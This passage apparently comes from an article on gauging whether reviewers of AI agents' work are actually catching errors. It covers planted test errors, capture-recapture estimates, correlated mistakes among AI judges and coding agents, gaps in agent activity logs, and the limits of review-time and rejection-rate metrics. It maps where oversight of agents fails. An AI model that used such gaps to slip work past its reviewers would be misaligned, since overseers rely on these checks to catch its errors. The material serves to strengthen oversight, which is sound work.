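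A planted error must never take effect, even if the reviewer approves it. At the airport, the gun appears only in the image, and in Anthropic's test, only the text on the screen changed. For code, the team should plant the error in a copy shown to the reviewer, not in the shared repository, where another agent could build on it before anyone removed it. The reviewer then has to examine the original, just as the airport's screeners had to look at a bag again without the fake threat. Buser and colleagues also warn that screeners who meet threats only in tests may assume a bag is safe once the system shows that no test image was added. A programmer who flags a suspicious line and learns that nobody planted it could likewise assume the line is safe.

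### Comparing two reviewers

Two people who review the same work separately can estimate how many errors both of them missed, without anyone planting any. Ecologists developed the method, called capture-recapture, to count animals, and researchers adapted it to software inspection in 1992. Briand, El Emam and Freimut (1998), in *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models and the Detection Profile Method*, derive the simplest version. If the reviewers find *n*₁ and *n*₂ errors, and *m* of these are the same, the estimated total is

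$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m}$$

Suppose one reviewer finds 12 errors, another finds 10, and six are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first one's errors, so presumably catches about half of all errors. That reviewer's 10 errors would then imply a total of about 20. Together the two found 16, which leaves about four. With such small counts, the 95% interval for the total runs from 16 to about 25, so between zero and about nine errors could remain.

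The formula assumes that an error one reviewer finds is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. In practice, some errors are obvious and others are subtle. If the work contained 15 more errors that neither reviewer could have recognised, both lists would be unchanged, but 19 errors would remain instead of four. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam concluded in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* that the method underestimates remaining faults for this kind of reason. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found no version of the method accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors.

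The formula can underestimate the total number of errors by more than half. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, had models review 30 AI-written programs, tutorials and scripts containing 150 planted errors. Two separate reviews by the same model together caught 42.7% of the errors, and about 52% of the errors caught appeared in both reviews. That is roughly 49 errors per review, with 33 in common. The formula would estimate a total of just over 70 from these counts, less than half of the actual 150.

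Adding more models doesn't necessarily solve this, because models can make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine AI judges was worth about two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) found a similar pattern in 48 programs that agents wrote to the same specification. Two or more programs failed on 429 of a million test inputs, compared with 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, where two human reviewers might well make the same mistake too.

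A second check seems to help more if it uses different evidence. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) used capture-recapture to estimate how many actions were missing from every log of an agent's work. The test system shut down the programs that forwarded the logs, so two activity logs often lost the same records. The 95% interval from those two logs alone contained the true count in only 10 of 277 runs. When Theodoro compared the activity logs with a record of what had changed by the end of the run, the interval contained the true count in 269 of the 277. Another 23 runs had technical problems, and counting them all as failures gives 269 of 300.

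Two people who read the same trace with the same checklist are much like the two activity logs in Theodoro, although Theodoro counted missing records rather than missed errors. One of the two reviewers could start from the finished result instead of the trace.

The estimate can also be too high if the two reviewers describe the same error differently and nobody notices, because that error is then not counted as shared. Failing to match two of the six shared errors would raise the estimate from 20 to 30. When the matching is careful, a large estimate is a good reason to keep looking, but a small one is weak evidence that the work is clean.

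### What review times and rejection rates can show

Most review software can record how long each decision takes and how often reviewers reject something, so these are the easiest signs of poor review to collect. A decision can be too fast for anyone to have read the item, as with Cigna's 1.2-second denials, but a slower decision doesn't prove that the reviewer read it.

Records of reviewer activity have the same weakness. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, most of the programmers who missed silent defects had done some extra checking, so a dashboard that counted test runs and opened files would have made them look diligent.

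Ghanem suggests comparing how often reviewers override the machine with how often it is wrong, and argues that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate isn't reviewing. That conclusion holds only after enough decisions. If 1% of steps contain an error, even a perfect reviewer has a 61% chance of finding nothing to reject in 50 steps. In 500 steps, the chance is below 1%, so the work of a reviewer who has rejected nothing is worth checking.

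A rejection rate that matches the agent's error rate doesn't show that the review works, either. If an agent gets 5% of its steps wrong, a reviewer who rejects 5% of steps at random matches that rate but catches only one error in 20. Reviewers can also reject work for reasons unrelated to errors. Buser and colleagues couldn't calculate false alarms at the airport partly because screeners rejected many bags for oversized liquids or electronics packed in the wrong place. Developers likewise reject changes because they dislike the style or have changed their minds about the feature.

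A falling rejection rate could mean that the agent has improved or that its reviewers have stopped looking. Planting errors in the agent's work can help tell which. If reviewers still catch as many of them as before, the agent has probably improved.
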